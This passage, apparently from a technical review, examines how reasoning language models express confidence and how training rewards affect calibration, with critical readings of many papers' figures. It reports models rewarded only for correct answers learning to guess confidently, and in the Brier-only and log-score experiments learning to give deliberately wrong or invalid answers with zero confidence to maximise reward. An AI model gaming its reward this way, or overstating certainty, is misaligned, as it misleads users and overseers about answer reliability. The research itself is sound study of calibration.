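The averaging formula explains why agreement behaves differently. Without a trace, the share of ten samples that agree roughly estimates the probability already given by the answer token, apart from distortions due to the sampling settings. With a trace, that share estimates the average over traces, which the token probability does not capture. We should therefore expect token probabilities to rank answers better than agreement does when there is no reasoning, and worse when there is. This held in all 16 comparisons without reasoning and in 15 of the 16 with prompted reasoning.

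Reasoning also lowered the calibration error of agreement in all 16 combinations, though the error on MMMU-Pro-Vision was still at least 0.28. The exception to the good results was pet breeds, where reasoning made agreement worse at ranking for all four models, so the paper's claim that agreement remains reliable on every dataset is too strong. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the best rankings on both pet breeds and OK-VQA came from the token probabilities of direct answers, which need only one short output. On those questions, reasoning either barely changed the model's accuracy or lowered it.

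### When the answer only repeats the trace

Text-only models show the same effect. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on commonsense questions and content moderation, sampling 64 outputs for each question. In 94.6% to 99.9% of outputs, depending on the model and dataset, the model assigned its final decision a probability above 0.99, whether the decision was right or wrong.

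The researchers then replaced a question's trace with a trace that had reached a different answer on another question. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer in the borrowed trace, again with a probability close to 1. For example, a model that had classified a prompt as safe would classify it as unsafe with near certainty when given reasoning about a different prompt. Yaldiz and colleagues conclude that the decision token only extracts the trace's conclusion, without assessing whether it is right.

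These models show strong causal reliance, at least on the conclusion of the trace, which makes them overconfident. If the trace fixes the answer, the answer's token probability is close to 100% regardless of accuracy, so the calibration error is close to the error rate. After RLVR, Qwen3-1.7B got 26.3% of its CommonsenseQA answers wrong and had a calibration error of 24.4 points. The information-flow definition of faithfulness requires this pattern, because an answer with little entropy once the trace is known usually has a token probability close to 100%.

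A model whose answers causally rely on its written reasoning is not necessarily well calibrated. When confidence is measured by token probability, training that strengthens this reliance can make overconfidence worse unless accuracy improves enough to compensate.

### Correcting the decision token

Yaldiz and colleagues also compared supervised training on the correct labels with GRPO. GRPO gave higher accuracy in all but one comparison, but on CommonsenseQA it left calibration errors of 15 to 24 points, compared with 6 to 9 after supervised training. But the supervised models answered without writing a trace, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the training method from that of writing a trace. The averaging argument suggests that the lack of a trace explains much of the difference.

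Their fix keeps GRPO for the trace but trains the decision token separately. The target probability is 100% for a correct decision, but if the decision is wrong, the target is an equal probability for each of the $K$ options. This lowered the calibration error in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. The reduction is up to 9 points according to the paper's abstract, but the largest in its results is 8.4. Accuracy changed by less than 3 points in either direction.

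These targets still leave some overconfidence. If decisions that follow from a certain kind of trace are right with probability $p$, the average target for the chosen option is

$$p + \frac{1-p}{K},$$

which is higher than $p$. With two options and $p = 0.6$, the model would learn to be 80% confident. A proper scoring rule, which some calibration rewards use, would not have this flaw. Supervised training without a trace still had the lower calibration error in 9 of the 12 comparisons.

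### Does reasoning improve stated confidence?

A model that writes out its reasoning can base its stated confidence on any doubts, failed checks and rival answers in the trace, as well as on the conclusion. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning models use this information well.

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with non-reasoning counterparts, using 1,000 questions from each of six datasets or subsets. The models chose one of ten confidence ranges, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every measure of calibration. (The printed results for two of the reasoning models, QwQ and Qwen3 Thinking, are identical in every column, which looks like a copying error, so the count may really cover only five models.)

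Mei and colleagues, on the other hand, found that reasoning models were overconfident and became more so with deeper reasoning. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini, but no non-reasoning models for comparison. Their findings are largely compatible with those of Yoon and colleagues, because a reasoning model can be overconfident and still be better calibrated than its non-reasoning counterpart. The reasoning models that Yoon and colleagues tested rarely stated confidence below 55%, and their calibration errors were still about 0.2 to 0.3 on NonambigQA, a set of factual questions.

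The finding about deeper reasoning is also weaker than it sounds. Mei and colleagues varied reasoning depth only for Claude and o3-mini, and deeper reasoning improved calibration on average. On the graduate-level science questions of GPQA, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and calibration error fell by 5.5. Calibration error rose on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions where accuracy barely improved.

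It also rose on questions that the models got wrong at every depth, by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. But accuracy on those questions is zero by selection, so the calibration error equals the average confidence. If deeper reasoning raises a model's accuracy on some type of question from 60% to 80%, and its confidence rises to match, the model will stay perfectly calibrated but be more confident about its remaining errors. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026) also argue in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* that long reasoning causes overconfidence, but in their small test the calibration error fell from light to heavy reasoning.

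### The same pair of models on different questions

*Thinking Out Loud* (Zeng, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) helps to locate the remaining disagreement because it tested Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, two models that Yoon and colleagues also used. The second model learned from the traces of a stronger reasoning model. Both studies asked the models to state their confidence. In each cell, the non-reasoning model comes first.

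| Questions | Study | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition mathematics) | Zeng and colleagues | 9.7% → 65.7% | 0.752 → 0.240 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | Zeng and colleagues | 39.4% → 62.6% | 0.411 → 0.217 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 |
| NonambigQA (facts) | Yoon and colleagues | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| FreshQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 35.2% → 36.3% | 0.438 → 0.483 |
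| SimpleQA (facts) | Zeng and colleagues | 5.3% → 7.3% | 0.623 → 0.702 |

Calibration error fell on AIME because the reasoning model was right far more often. Its average confidence was not lower. If both models were overconfident at every level, average confidence equals accuracy plus calibration error, and it rose from about 85% to 90%. On TriviaQA and NonambigQA, accuracy hardly changed, so the lower error there reflects better statements of confidence.

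The real conflict between the studies is over factual questions, and difficulty may explain part of it. A model that rarely states confidence below 55% can be well calibrated when it knows most of the answers, but not when it gets 7% right. The studies also asked for confidence differently, and Zeng and colleagues left out questions that a model declined to answer. That omission does not explain the conflict, because on factual questions that both models attempted, the reasoning model still had a higher calibration error (0.640 against 0.591) with almost the same accuracy. The reasoning model also declined only 76 questions, while its counterpart declined 2,492, so it was much more prone to what Gui and colleagues call overconfidence, which is answering when it should abstain.

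Scale and training also matter. DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model trained with reinforcement learning, had a lower calibration error on SimpleQA than the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 (0.324 against 0.515). *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) found only minor differences between reasoning and instruction-tuned models on short factual questions, including TriviaQA. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models stated 88% confidence on average, and that stated confidence correlated more strongly with correctness in reasoning models.

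### What the trace contributes

Yoon and colleagues also have evidence that the content of the trace matters. They cut off traces at intervals and asked the model for an answer and its confidence in it. As the traces got longer, calibration mostly improved steadily for reasoning models but not for non-reasoning models.

They then edited the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, keeping only the parts that directly supported its final answer. The calibration error on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no trace at all (0.150). Removing hedging phrases raised it less, to 0.109, and removing the passage in which the model assessed its own confidence raised it to 0.063. Adding three examples of exploratory reasoning to the prompt also improved the calibration of the non-reasoning models.

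A model can evidently base its confidence on a trace that considers and rejects alternatives, but not on a one-sided argument. The length of the trace matters less, since forcing the model to continue with "Wait" did not reliably help. Mei and colleagues gave a finished trace to a fresh copy of the model and asked it to look for flaws, which improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude more overconfident.

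Even so, stated confidence may not be a direct estimate of correctness. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that stated confidence was a better predictor of whether a model would later commit to its answer or abstain than of whether the answer was right. The result also held for reasoning models.

### Confidence along the trace

Some methods avoid the problem with the answer token by using the probabilities of tokens throughout the trace. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) studied how training affects this signal. The researchers trained one 7-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics problems in three ways: supervised training on a stronger model's correct traces, reinforcement learning with an outcome reward, and on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own traces and learns to match the stronger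 model's token probabilities. They measured how useful confidence was for ranking and selection, not calibration error.

The training method that made confidence most informative depended on the stage. Before the trace, confidence was the best guide to a problem's difficulty in distilled models. In models trained with reinforcement learning, it tended to be higher on the problems they failed. This confidence was measured on the first token of the trace, however, so it may mostly reflect how predictable the opening words are. On competition problems, supervised training gave the clearest signal during the trace for stopping bad attempts early.

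Confidence measured after the trace was most useful for the model trained with reinforcement learning. For that model, voting among only the 10% most confident traces raised average accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, but the same filter lowered it by about 5 points for each of the other two models. In the distilled model, confidence towards the end of the trace was higher for wrong traces than for right ones. The average weights four test sets equally, and two of them have only 30 problems each, so a handful of problems accounts for much of the gain.

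In *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?*, Mallappa (2026) suggests that some signals of this kind simply reflect trace length. The paper audits a popular method that averages token confidence over a sliding window of 2,048 tokens and scores each trace by its lowest average. A longer trace has more chances to reach a low average, so its score tends to be lower for that reason alone.

Mallappa sampled 16 traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model for each of 500 mathematics problems. The table shows how often a correct trace scored higher than an incorrect one for the same problem, where 50% is chance.

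| Score | MATH500 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest average confidence | 58.5% | 62.5% |
| Shorter trace preferred | 71.5% | 63.6% |
| Lowest average confidence, with the effect of length removed | 48.6% | 52.0% |

Average confidence over the whole trace, which Li and colleagues used for their filter, also carried little information once the effect of length was removed. Length may therefore account for some of their gain after reinforcement learning. The audit is small, because only 127 problems had both right and wrong traces to compare. Removing the effect of length may also discard real information, since models tend to write more when they struggle with a problem, but that information is available directly from the token count.

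### The limits of agreement

Agreement across samples corrects the error in the worked example by replacing 99% with about 60%. It recovers the model's average over its traces, but that average can still be wrong. If all ten traces contain the same mistake, agreement on the wrong answer is 100%.

*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) treats agreement as a proxy for confidence, not as a probability of being right, although agreement tracked accuracy across 36 combinations of model and dataset. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that agreement correlated positively with correctness in all 12 comparisons, but the correlation never exceeded 0.6. In one analysis, when at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed, the majority answer was still wrong 48% of the time.

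Reasoning may make a model's samples more likely to share the same mistake. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compared the same model with and without a trace on five benchmarks, and found that reasoning concentrated its errors. Taking a vote among eight samples instead of using one appeared to help three times as much without reasoning as with it. Across 280 combinations of method, model and dataset, weighting the votes by the model's confidence was never significantly better than a simple majority.

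## Do the words of a trace convey the model's own uncertainty?

People who read a trace rarely see token probabilities or repeated samples, so they judge how sure the model is from wording such as "clearly", "probably" or "wait, that may be wrong". A text is *faithfully calibrated* if the certainty it expresses matches the model's internal certainty. This is another sense of "faithful", closest to disclosure but applied to the model's uncertainty.

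Ordinary calibration compares a model's confidence with its accuracy, whereas faithful calibration compares the confidence it expresses with its internal confidence. Suppose a model is internally 60% sure that Freddie Mercury died in 1991 but writes that he "clearly" died that year. The date is right, but the wording overstates the model's confidence. If the model is instead 95% sure of 1987 and writes "almost certainly 1987", its wording is faithful even though the answer is wrong.

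### A score for each step

Gani, Meskin and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models*, give each step $s_i$ of a trace the score

$$F(s_i) = 1 - |D(s_i) - C(s_i)|,$$

where $D$ is the confidence the words express and $C$ is the model's internal confidence, both from 0 to 1. If "clearly" expresses 0.95 and the internal confidence is 0.60, the step scores 0.65. With "probably", at about 0.69, it would score 0.91.

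A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, rates the expressed confidence. Its prompt contains rated examples, including 0.689 for a sentence saying that someone was "probably born" in a certain town and 1.0 for "The answer is 100." Its ratings correlated strongly with people's ratings on short answers (0.88) but less strongly on longer texts (0.63).

Nobody can read off a model's internal confidence directly, so the researchers estimated it in three ways:

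- Recurrent Confidence Chain (RCC) combines the probabilities of the tokens in a step, using the model's internal states to link it to the step before. It then averages the result with the running confidence from earlier steps, which gets 60% of the weight.
- DeepConf looks at the five likeliest candidates for each token. Its value is high when the probability is concentrated on few of them.
- Sampling consistency gives the model the question and all the earlier steps, draws ten continuations, and takes the share that a small judge model finds consistent with the original step.

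A trace's score is the average over its steps. To score a whole dataset, the researchers sort the traces by internal confidence into groups of equal size and weight each group by the range of confidence it spans. This prevents a model from scoring well just because it is confident, and sounds it, on most questions.

### How much depends on the estimator

The study covered seven models and five datasets, from competition mathematics to legal reasoning. Its main results are for QwQ-32B and an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The average expressed confidence was 0.628 for QwQ-32B and 0.717 for the distilled model.

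| Estimator | Distilled model: internal confidence | Distilled model: score | QwQ-32B: internal confidence | QwQ-32B: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RCC | 0.730 | 0.771 | 0.813 | 0.734 |
| DeepConf | 0.766 | 0.784 | 0.694 | 0.759 |
| Sampling consistency | 0.682 | 0.660 | 0.760 | 0.674 |

Gani and colleagues call this moderate faithful calibration. That label may be too favorable, because two numbers drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1 would score 0.67 on average, about what both models scored under sampling consistency. Which model appears more faithful also depends on the estimator, as does whether the distilled model's words overstate or understate its confidence.

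The disagreement remains when the text is identical. In one trace, QwQ-32B considered whether a sentence in a court ruling overturned an earlier decision. The judge rated the trace's expressed confidence at 0.565. Internal confidence was 0.676 by DeepConf, for a score of 0.870, and 0.880 by sampling consistency, for a score of 0.615. Across traces, expressed confidence correlated at 0.63 with DeepConf but only 0.10 with sampling consistency.

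None of the three is a clean measure of the probability the model assigns to a step being true. DeepConf averages the negative logarithms of the five probabilities, divides by 8 and caps the result at 1. If two candidates have about 50% each and the other three have 0.001% each, the score is 0.90, even though the model is evenly split between the first two. The researchers chose 8 to fit the range of values they had observed, and a different divisor would change the scores.

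Sampling consistency is measured with the earlier steps fixed, so it has the same weakness as the probability of an answer token. Once a trace has named Elvis Presley as the singer, nearly every continuation may give 1977 as the year he died, even if the model was unsure about the singer. A hedge that reflects this earlier doubt would then count as unfaithful.

The scores show that faithful calibration differs from accuracy. The distilled model got only 6.3% of answers right on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, compared with 62.8% on the competition mathematics, but its faithful calibration score was about the same on both. Its wording was fairly assertive on the expert questions (0.680), and all three estimates of its internal confidence were similarly high (0.653 to 0.726).

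### Hesitant style without lower confidence

To isolate the effect of reasoning training, Gani and colleagues compared two instruction-tuned models with versions fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. On graduate-level questions, the expressed confidence of Qwen2.5-7B fell from 0.959 to 0.584 after this training, while its RCC confidence rose from 0.911 to 0.925. Its faithfulness score fell from 0.884 to 0.642. They conclude that the training made the models sound more cautious without making them less certain internally.

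This is plausible, since a model trained on another model's traces can learn its hesitant wording without being uncertain in the same places. But the high score before training may only mean that the model was nearly always confident and sounded that way. The comparison also leaves out sampling consistency, and the judge may exaggerate how hesitant the new traces are. One of the judge's rated examples is a question, with a score of 0.011. A step such as "What if I try $x = 3$?" could get a similar score, although it contains no claim that the model could be sure or unsure about.

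The words in the study's examples were more often too cautious than too assertive. Internal confidence exceeded expressed confidence in 65.4% of cases under RCC and 54.1% under DeepConf, while the split was almost even under sampling consistency.

Prompts did little to improve the match. One prompt told the models that they were precisely aware of their uncertainty and listed phrases with probabilities, such as "almost certain" for 0.92. When this prompt was combined with an instruction to express confidence in the trace, the distilled model's average accuracy rose from 50% to 55%, but its faithfulness scores changed by less than 0.01.

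### Do hedges have a stable meaning?

A model might use "perhaps" differently from people but consistently enough that a reader could learn what the word indicates. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested this with 13 models and 11 datasets. They defined a phrase's meaning for a model as the model's average internal confidence in the sentences where it used the phrase, estimated from repeated samples.

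These meanings carried over fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, with average errors of 0.08 to 0.16, but less well to other datasets, where the errors were 0.12 to 0.29. Different phrases also had similar average confidence. Most models seemed to rank phrases consistently across datasets, but much of this consistency came from the difference between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the rank correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. So a hedge may indicate that the model is less sure, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" adds little information.

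Hedging is also some evidence that an answer is wrong. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, compared with 40.2% of unhedged ones. But 75.3% of the wrong answers had no hedge, so a reader who relied on hedges would miss most mistakes. The evidence from reasoning traces is mixed. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) found more hedges per thousand characters in wrong traces than in right ones on one set of tasks, but no clear difference on another.

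### Accuracy and stated confidence inside the model

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for the source of the mismatch inside three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They used linear probes, which are simple regressions that predict a quantity from a model's activations (the numbers it computes at a given layer). If a probe predicts well, its weights define a direction in the space of activations along which the quantity varies.

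One probe predicted how often the model would answer a question correctly over 50 attempts, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B. Another predicted the confidence the model would state. The two probes' directions were nearly at right angles, with a cosine similarity below 0.04.

Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to orthogonal, so the low cosine shows little by itself. Miao and Ungar's removal test is more convincing. When they removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, the probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its explanatory power. The models evidently contained information about their chances of success that their stated confidence barely reflected.

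One way to check that the confidence direction affects what a model writes is steering, which means adding a vector to the activations while the model generates text. The vector here was the model's average activations when prompted to be more confident about a question, minus its average activations when prompted to be less confident about the same question. On mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B stated 45% confidence on average without steering, 18% with the strongest negative steering and 86% with the strongest positive steering.

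Using the accuracy probe to choose a steering strength for each question cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 35.1 to 3.3 points for Mistral-7B, from 14.9 to 3.7 for Llama and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen. The improvement relies on the probe, since steering mainly makes the model state the probe's estimate.

### Does reasoning interfere with stated confidence?

Miao and Ungar also report a "reasoning contamination effect". The directions for confidence and accuracy were weakly aligned (cosine up to +0.26) when Qwen2.5-7B only had to rate its confidence, but opposed (cosine as low as −0.63) when it also had to solve the problem. They calculated these directions from differences between group averages, not from the probes, and the two values come from different layers. They conclude that reasoning disrupts the model's assessment of its own confidence.

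The experiment shows that asking a model to rate its confidence and solve a problem in the same prompt changes its internal state. It does not show what happens once the model has reasoned, because the prompt asked for the confidence rating first and the researchers recorded the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

*Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) looked for the effect in one model's finished traces. Trace length correlated with stated confidence at −0.41, or −0.36 after adjusting for difficulty. The paper notes that contamination could explain this, but so could hard questions that need more tokens and warrant less confidence.

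Other evidence suggests that a finished trace can make a model's stated confidence more informative. Yoon and colleagues found that models were better calibrated when they stated their confidence after a trace that explored alternatives. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* reports that confidence stated after a trace separated right from wrong answers better than token probabilities did in four of seven comparisons.

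Signs of doubt in a trace may also have a different internal source from stated confidence. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (2026) steered 32-billion-parameter reasoning models along a "commit" direction. This changed their stated confidence, on a scale from 0 to 9, by an average of less than 1 point. Steering along a separate confidence direction often changed it by more than 2 points.

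### What readers take from a trace

A trace's wording can affect how people judge an answer, whether or not it reflects the model's uncertainty. *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a preregistered study in which 559 people each solved ten logic problems in the style of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. An AI assistant showed them its answer alone, its answer with a summary of its reasoning, or a full trace followed by a button that revealed the answer. The assistant was right on five of the ten problems, and participants did not know which.

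| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of ten | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' estimate of that number | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Average confidence in each answer | 80.7% | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Brier score of that confidence | 0.289 | 0.296 | 0.342 |
| Trust in the assistant, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

Participants in every group overestimated their scores, and those who saw full traces did so the most. The paper attributes this partly to traces inflating people's confidence, but neither estimated scores nor average confidence differed significantly between groups. The full-trace group overestimated more because its members solved fewer problems and didn't notice. All three groups had Brier scores worse than 0.25, the score for stating 50% confidence every time.

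The lower score with full traces may not be due to the traces. GPT-5 produced the answers and summaries for the other groups, but its full traces are not available, so Fernandes and colleagues used a smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, for the full-trace group. They chose problems on which the two models scored equally, but the smaller model may still have made different mistakes or written less clearly. The full-trace group was also the only one that had to press a button to get the answer. Neither problem affects the comparison between summaries and answers alone, in which summaries raised trust without improving performance.

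How people used the traces may matter more than the format. In written comments, 35% of the full-trace group said they relied mainly on the assistant for answers, while 21% said they worked out their own answer and compared it with the assistant's reasoning.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked people to judge AI answers to science and mathematics problems that most of them could not solve. Half of the answers were wrong. The paper concludes that traces are "persuasive but not informative", and that only arguments both for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures don't support such a sharp contrast. People accepted 76% of right answers when they saw a trace, up from 61% when they saw the answer alone. Their acceptance of wrong answers, calculated from the reported accuracy, rose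 only from 53% to 55%. Their judgments were correct 60.4% of the time both with a trace and with arguments for and against, compared with 53.8% with the answer alone. With only 25 people per condition, these gains could be due to chance.

Tone affects trust as well. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), where people judged AI reasoning about moral scenarios, omissions and a confident tone were the strongest predictors of misplaced trust. Hedges can reduce misplaced trust if they appear where the AI is wrong. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) hedged exactly the turns of a collaborative task on which the AI was wrong. People's acceptance of those turns fell from 59% to 34%, with no significant change for the correct ones. Another version also hedged some correct turns, and people's ratings of how likely those turns were to be correct fell from about 82 to 59 out of 100.

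## Why does rewarding only correct answers teach guessing, and do calibration rewards correct it?

A model's hedges and percentages help readers only if training encouraged the model to make them accurate. An outcome reward doesn't do this, because it is the same however confident the answer sounds. It also favours even a doubtful answer over "I don't know".

### Why guessing pays

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students taking an exam that gives one point for a right answer and nothing for an error or a blank. If a guess has probability $p$ of being right, it earns $p$ points on average, while a blank earns zero, so guessing is better however small $p$ is. Even guessing a birthday at random, with a chance of about 1 in 365, scores better on average than "I don't know". When the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and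 told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" mainly criticizes benchmarks. Of the ten popular ones it examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale, but its rubric may still score an admission of ignorance below a fair answer that contains false statements. The outcome reward in RLVR is also 1 or 0, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected reward than "I don't know".

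GRPO would pass this incentive on to the model. Suppose that in a group of eight outputs, one is a correct guess, four are wrong guesses and three are "I don't know". The correct guess gets an advantage of about +2.65 and each of the others gets −0.38, so training discourages abstentions as much as errors. If no guess is right, every advantage is zero, so abstaining doesn't get a positive advantage in either case.

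### Moving the threshold

A penalty for errors changes this. Let a right answer earn $a$, an abstention 0 and an error $-b$. Answering then beats abstaining when

$$pa - (1-p)b > 0, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{b}{a+b}.$$

With no penalty the threshold is zero, as in the exam above. Kalai and colleagues propose that each benchmark question state a threshold $t$, with one point for a right answer and a penalty of $t/(1-t)$ for an error, so that the formula gives a threshold of exactly $t$. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 50% and 9 for 90%. (For 75% the paper prints a penalty of 2, but $t/(1-t)$ is 3.) One model can then do well at every threshold, because the question states how much risk is acceptable.

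*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) builds such a penalty into training. A right answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and an error −1, so guessing scores better on average than abstaining only when the chance of being right is above one half. In the group of eight above, the right guess now gets an advantage of about +1.98, each abstention +0.54 and each error −0.90. An abstention's advantage is positive whenever the errors in its group outnumber the right answers.

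They also varied the reward for abstaining. If this reward is $d$ instead of 0, the threshold becomes $(b+d)/(a+b)$, which is 25% when $d$ is −0.5 and 75% when $d$ is +0.5. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B on CRAG, a set of factual questions with retrieved documents. The thresholds and the last column are calculated from the paper's figures.

| Training | Threshold | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Right, of those attempted |
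|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (prompt only) | – | 48.8% | 43.5% | 7.7% | 53% |
| Errors and abstentions both earn −1 | 0% | 60.3% | 39.5% | 0.2% | 60% |
| Abstaining earns −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 68% |
| Abstaining earns 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 74% |
| Abstaining earns +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 76% |

The threshold changed the model's behavior as expected. When abstaining earned no more than a wrong answer, the model almost stopped abstaining. The 50% threshold halved its errors and lowered accuracy by under 4 points, and some of those lost right answers were presumably lucky guesses.

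Wei and colleagues conclude that a neutral reward for abstaining works best. But their main score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, which is the same as the neutral reward. If we instead give half a point for each abstention, the model with the 75% threshold scores higher, at 51.6 against 49.2, so the best threshold depends on how harmful an error is.

The model also seems to misjudge its chances of being right. At the 75% threshold, 76% of the answers it gave were right. If it had judged its chances perfectly, each of those answers would have had at least a 75% chance of being right, and the average would have been well above that. On the harder questions of MuSiQue, the model with the 50% threshold gave slightly more wrong answers (15.9%) than right ones (15.0%), so it would have scored better by refusing every question.

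### A reward for honest confidence

A threshold teaches a model to decide whether its chances are above or below one value. It doesn't teach the model to distinguish 55% from 95%. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, therefore have the model state its confidence $c$ after it answers, and subtract a Brier penalty from the outcome reward. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. With $o = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

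$$R = o - (c-o)^2.$$

If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected reward is

$$p - \bigl[p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2\bigr] = 2pc - c^2 = p^2 - (c-p)^2.$$

In the last form, the reward is highest when $c = p$, so the model does best by stating its true chance of being right. It then earns $p^2$, which grows with $p$, so it also does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. Suppose the answer 1991 has a 60% chance of being right and 1977 has a 40% chance. Answering 1991 with 60% confidence earns 0.36 on average. Answering 1991 with 90% confidence earns 0.27, and answering 1977 with 40% confidence earns 0.16.

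The reward also favours a model that can tell easy questions from hard ones. Suppose a model has a 100% chance of being right on half the questions and a 20% chance on the other half. If it states 60% confidence on every question, it is perfectly calibrated and earns an average reward of 0.36. If it states 100% on the easy questions and 20% on the hard ones, it earns 0.52.

RLCR doesn't stop the model from guessing, since $p^2$ is positive for any chance at all. It gives the model a reason to label a guess as one, and the user can then set a threshold. The two kinds of reward are in fact closely related. Pick a threshold $t$ at random between 0 and 1, pay $1-t$ for a right answer, charge $t$ for an error, and let the model answer only if its stated confidence exceeds $t$. Its average payoff is

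$$\int_0^c (o-t)\,dt = oc - \tfrac{1}{2}c^2,$$

which is exactly half the RLCR reward. So RLCR rewards good decisions at every threshold at once, where the standard version of TruthRL rewards them at one.

### Why the Brier penalty fails on its own

With the Brier penalty alone and no outcome reward, a model that honestly reports its chance $p$ of being right would earn $-p(1-p)$ on average. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, that is −0.24. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0, the highest score possible. When Damani and colleagues trained a model further with only this penalty, its accuracy fell to 0% and its calibration became perfect. When they applied the same penalty only to the confidence statement and the analysis before it, not to the answer, accuracy held at 62.0%.

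The reward for a right answer, $\lambda$, also has to be large enough. The honest model's expected reward is $\lambda p - p(1-p)$, which rises with $p$ over the whole range only if $\lambda$ is at least 1, the value RLCR uses. If $\lambda$ were 0.5, an answer with a 40% chance of being right would earn −0.04 on average, so a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence, which earns 0, would again be better.

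With the logarithmic score, another proper scoring rule, no finite weight on correctness can always make a real attempt earn more than a deliberate error, because the penalty for confident errors has no upper limit. With a weight of 1 and natural logarithms, any answer with less than about a 65% chance of being right earns less on average than a deliberate error. In a toy task where the model had to predict the next draw from five options, the logarithmic version learned to give an invalid answer with zero confidence nearly every time, while the Brier version got 34.4% right. On real questions from HotpotQA, however, the logarithmic version did not collapse and performed only slightly worse than RLCR, perhaps because the model never discovered during training that deliberate errors could earn more.

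### What RLCR achieved

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, most of which need facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often lacked the evidence it needed. In the table, "ranking" is the probability that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one, and 0.50 is chance level. The figures for other datasets are averages over six that the model did not train on, covering facts, mathematics, science and common sense.

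| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking | Other datasets: accuracy | Calibration error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Outcome reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Outcome reward, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

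After training with the outcome reward alone, the model's calibration error equaled its error rate, because it stated close to 100% confidence in nearly every answer. This can look like good calibration on easy questions, as it did on CommonsenseQA, where every method got about 90% right.

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by less than a point. On the other datasets it more than halved the error, to 0.21, which is still large. The model's confidence was also inconsistent on those datasets. When the researchers sampled several answers to a question with only one right answer, the model's confidence in the different answers often added up to more than 100%.

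The gains were smaller in some other settings. Training on mathematics reduced the error on mathematical questions from 0.26 to 0.10, but the separate classifier also reached 0.10 and ranked answers better. RLCR reduced Qwen3-8B's error on HotpotQA only from 0.36 to 0.23.

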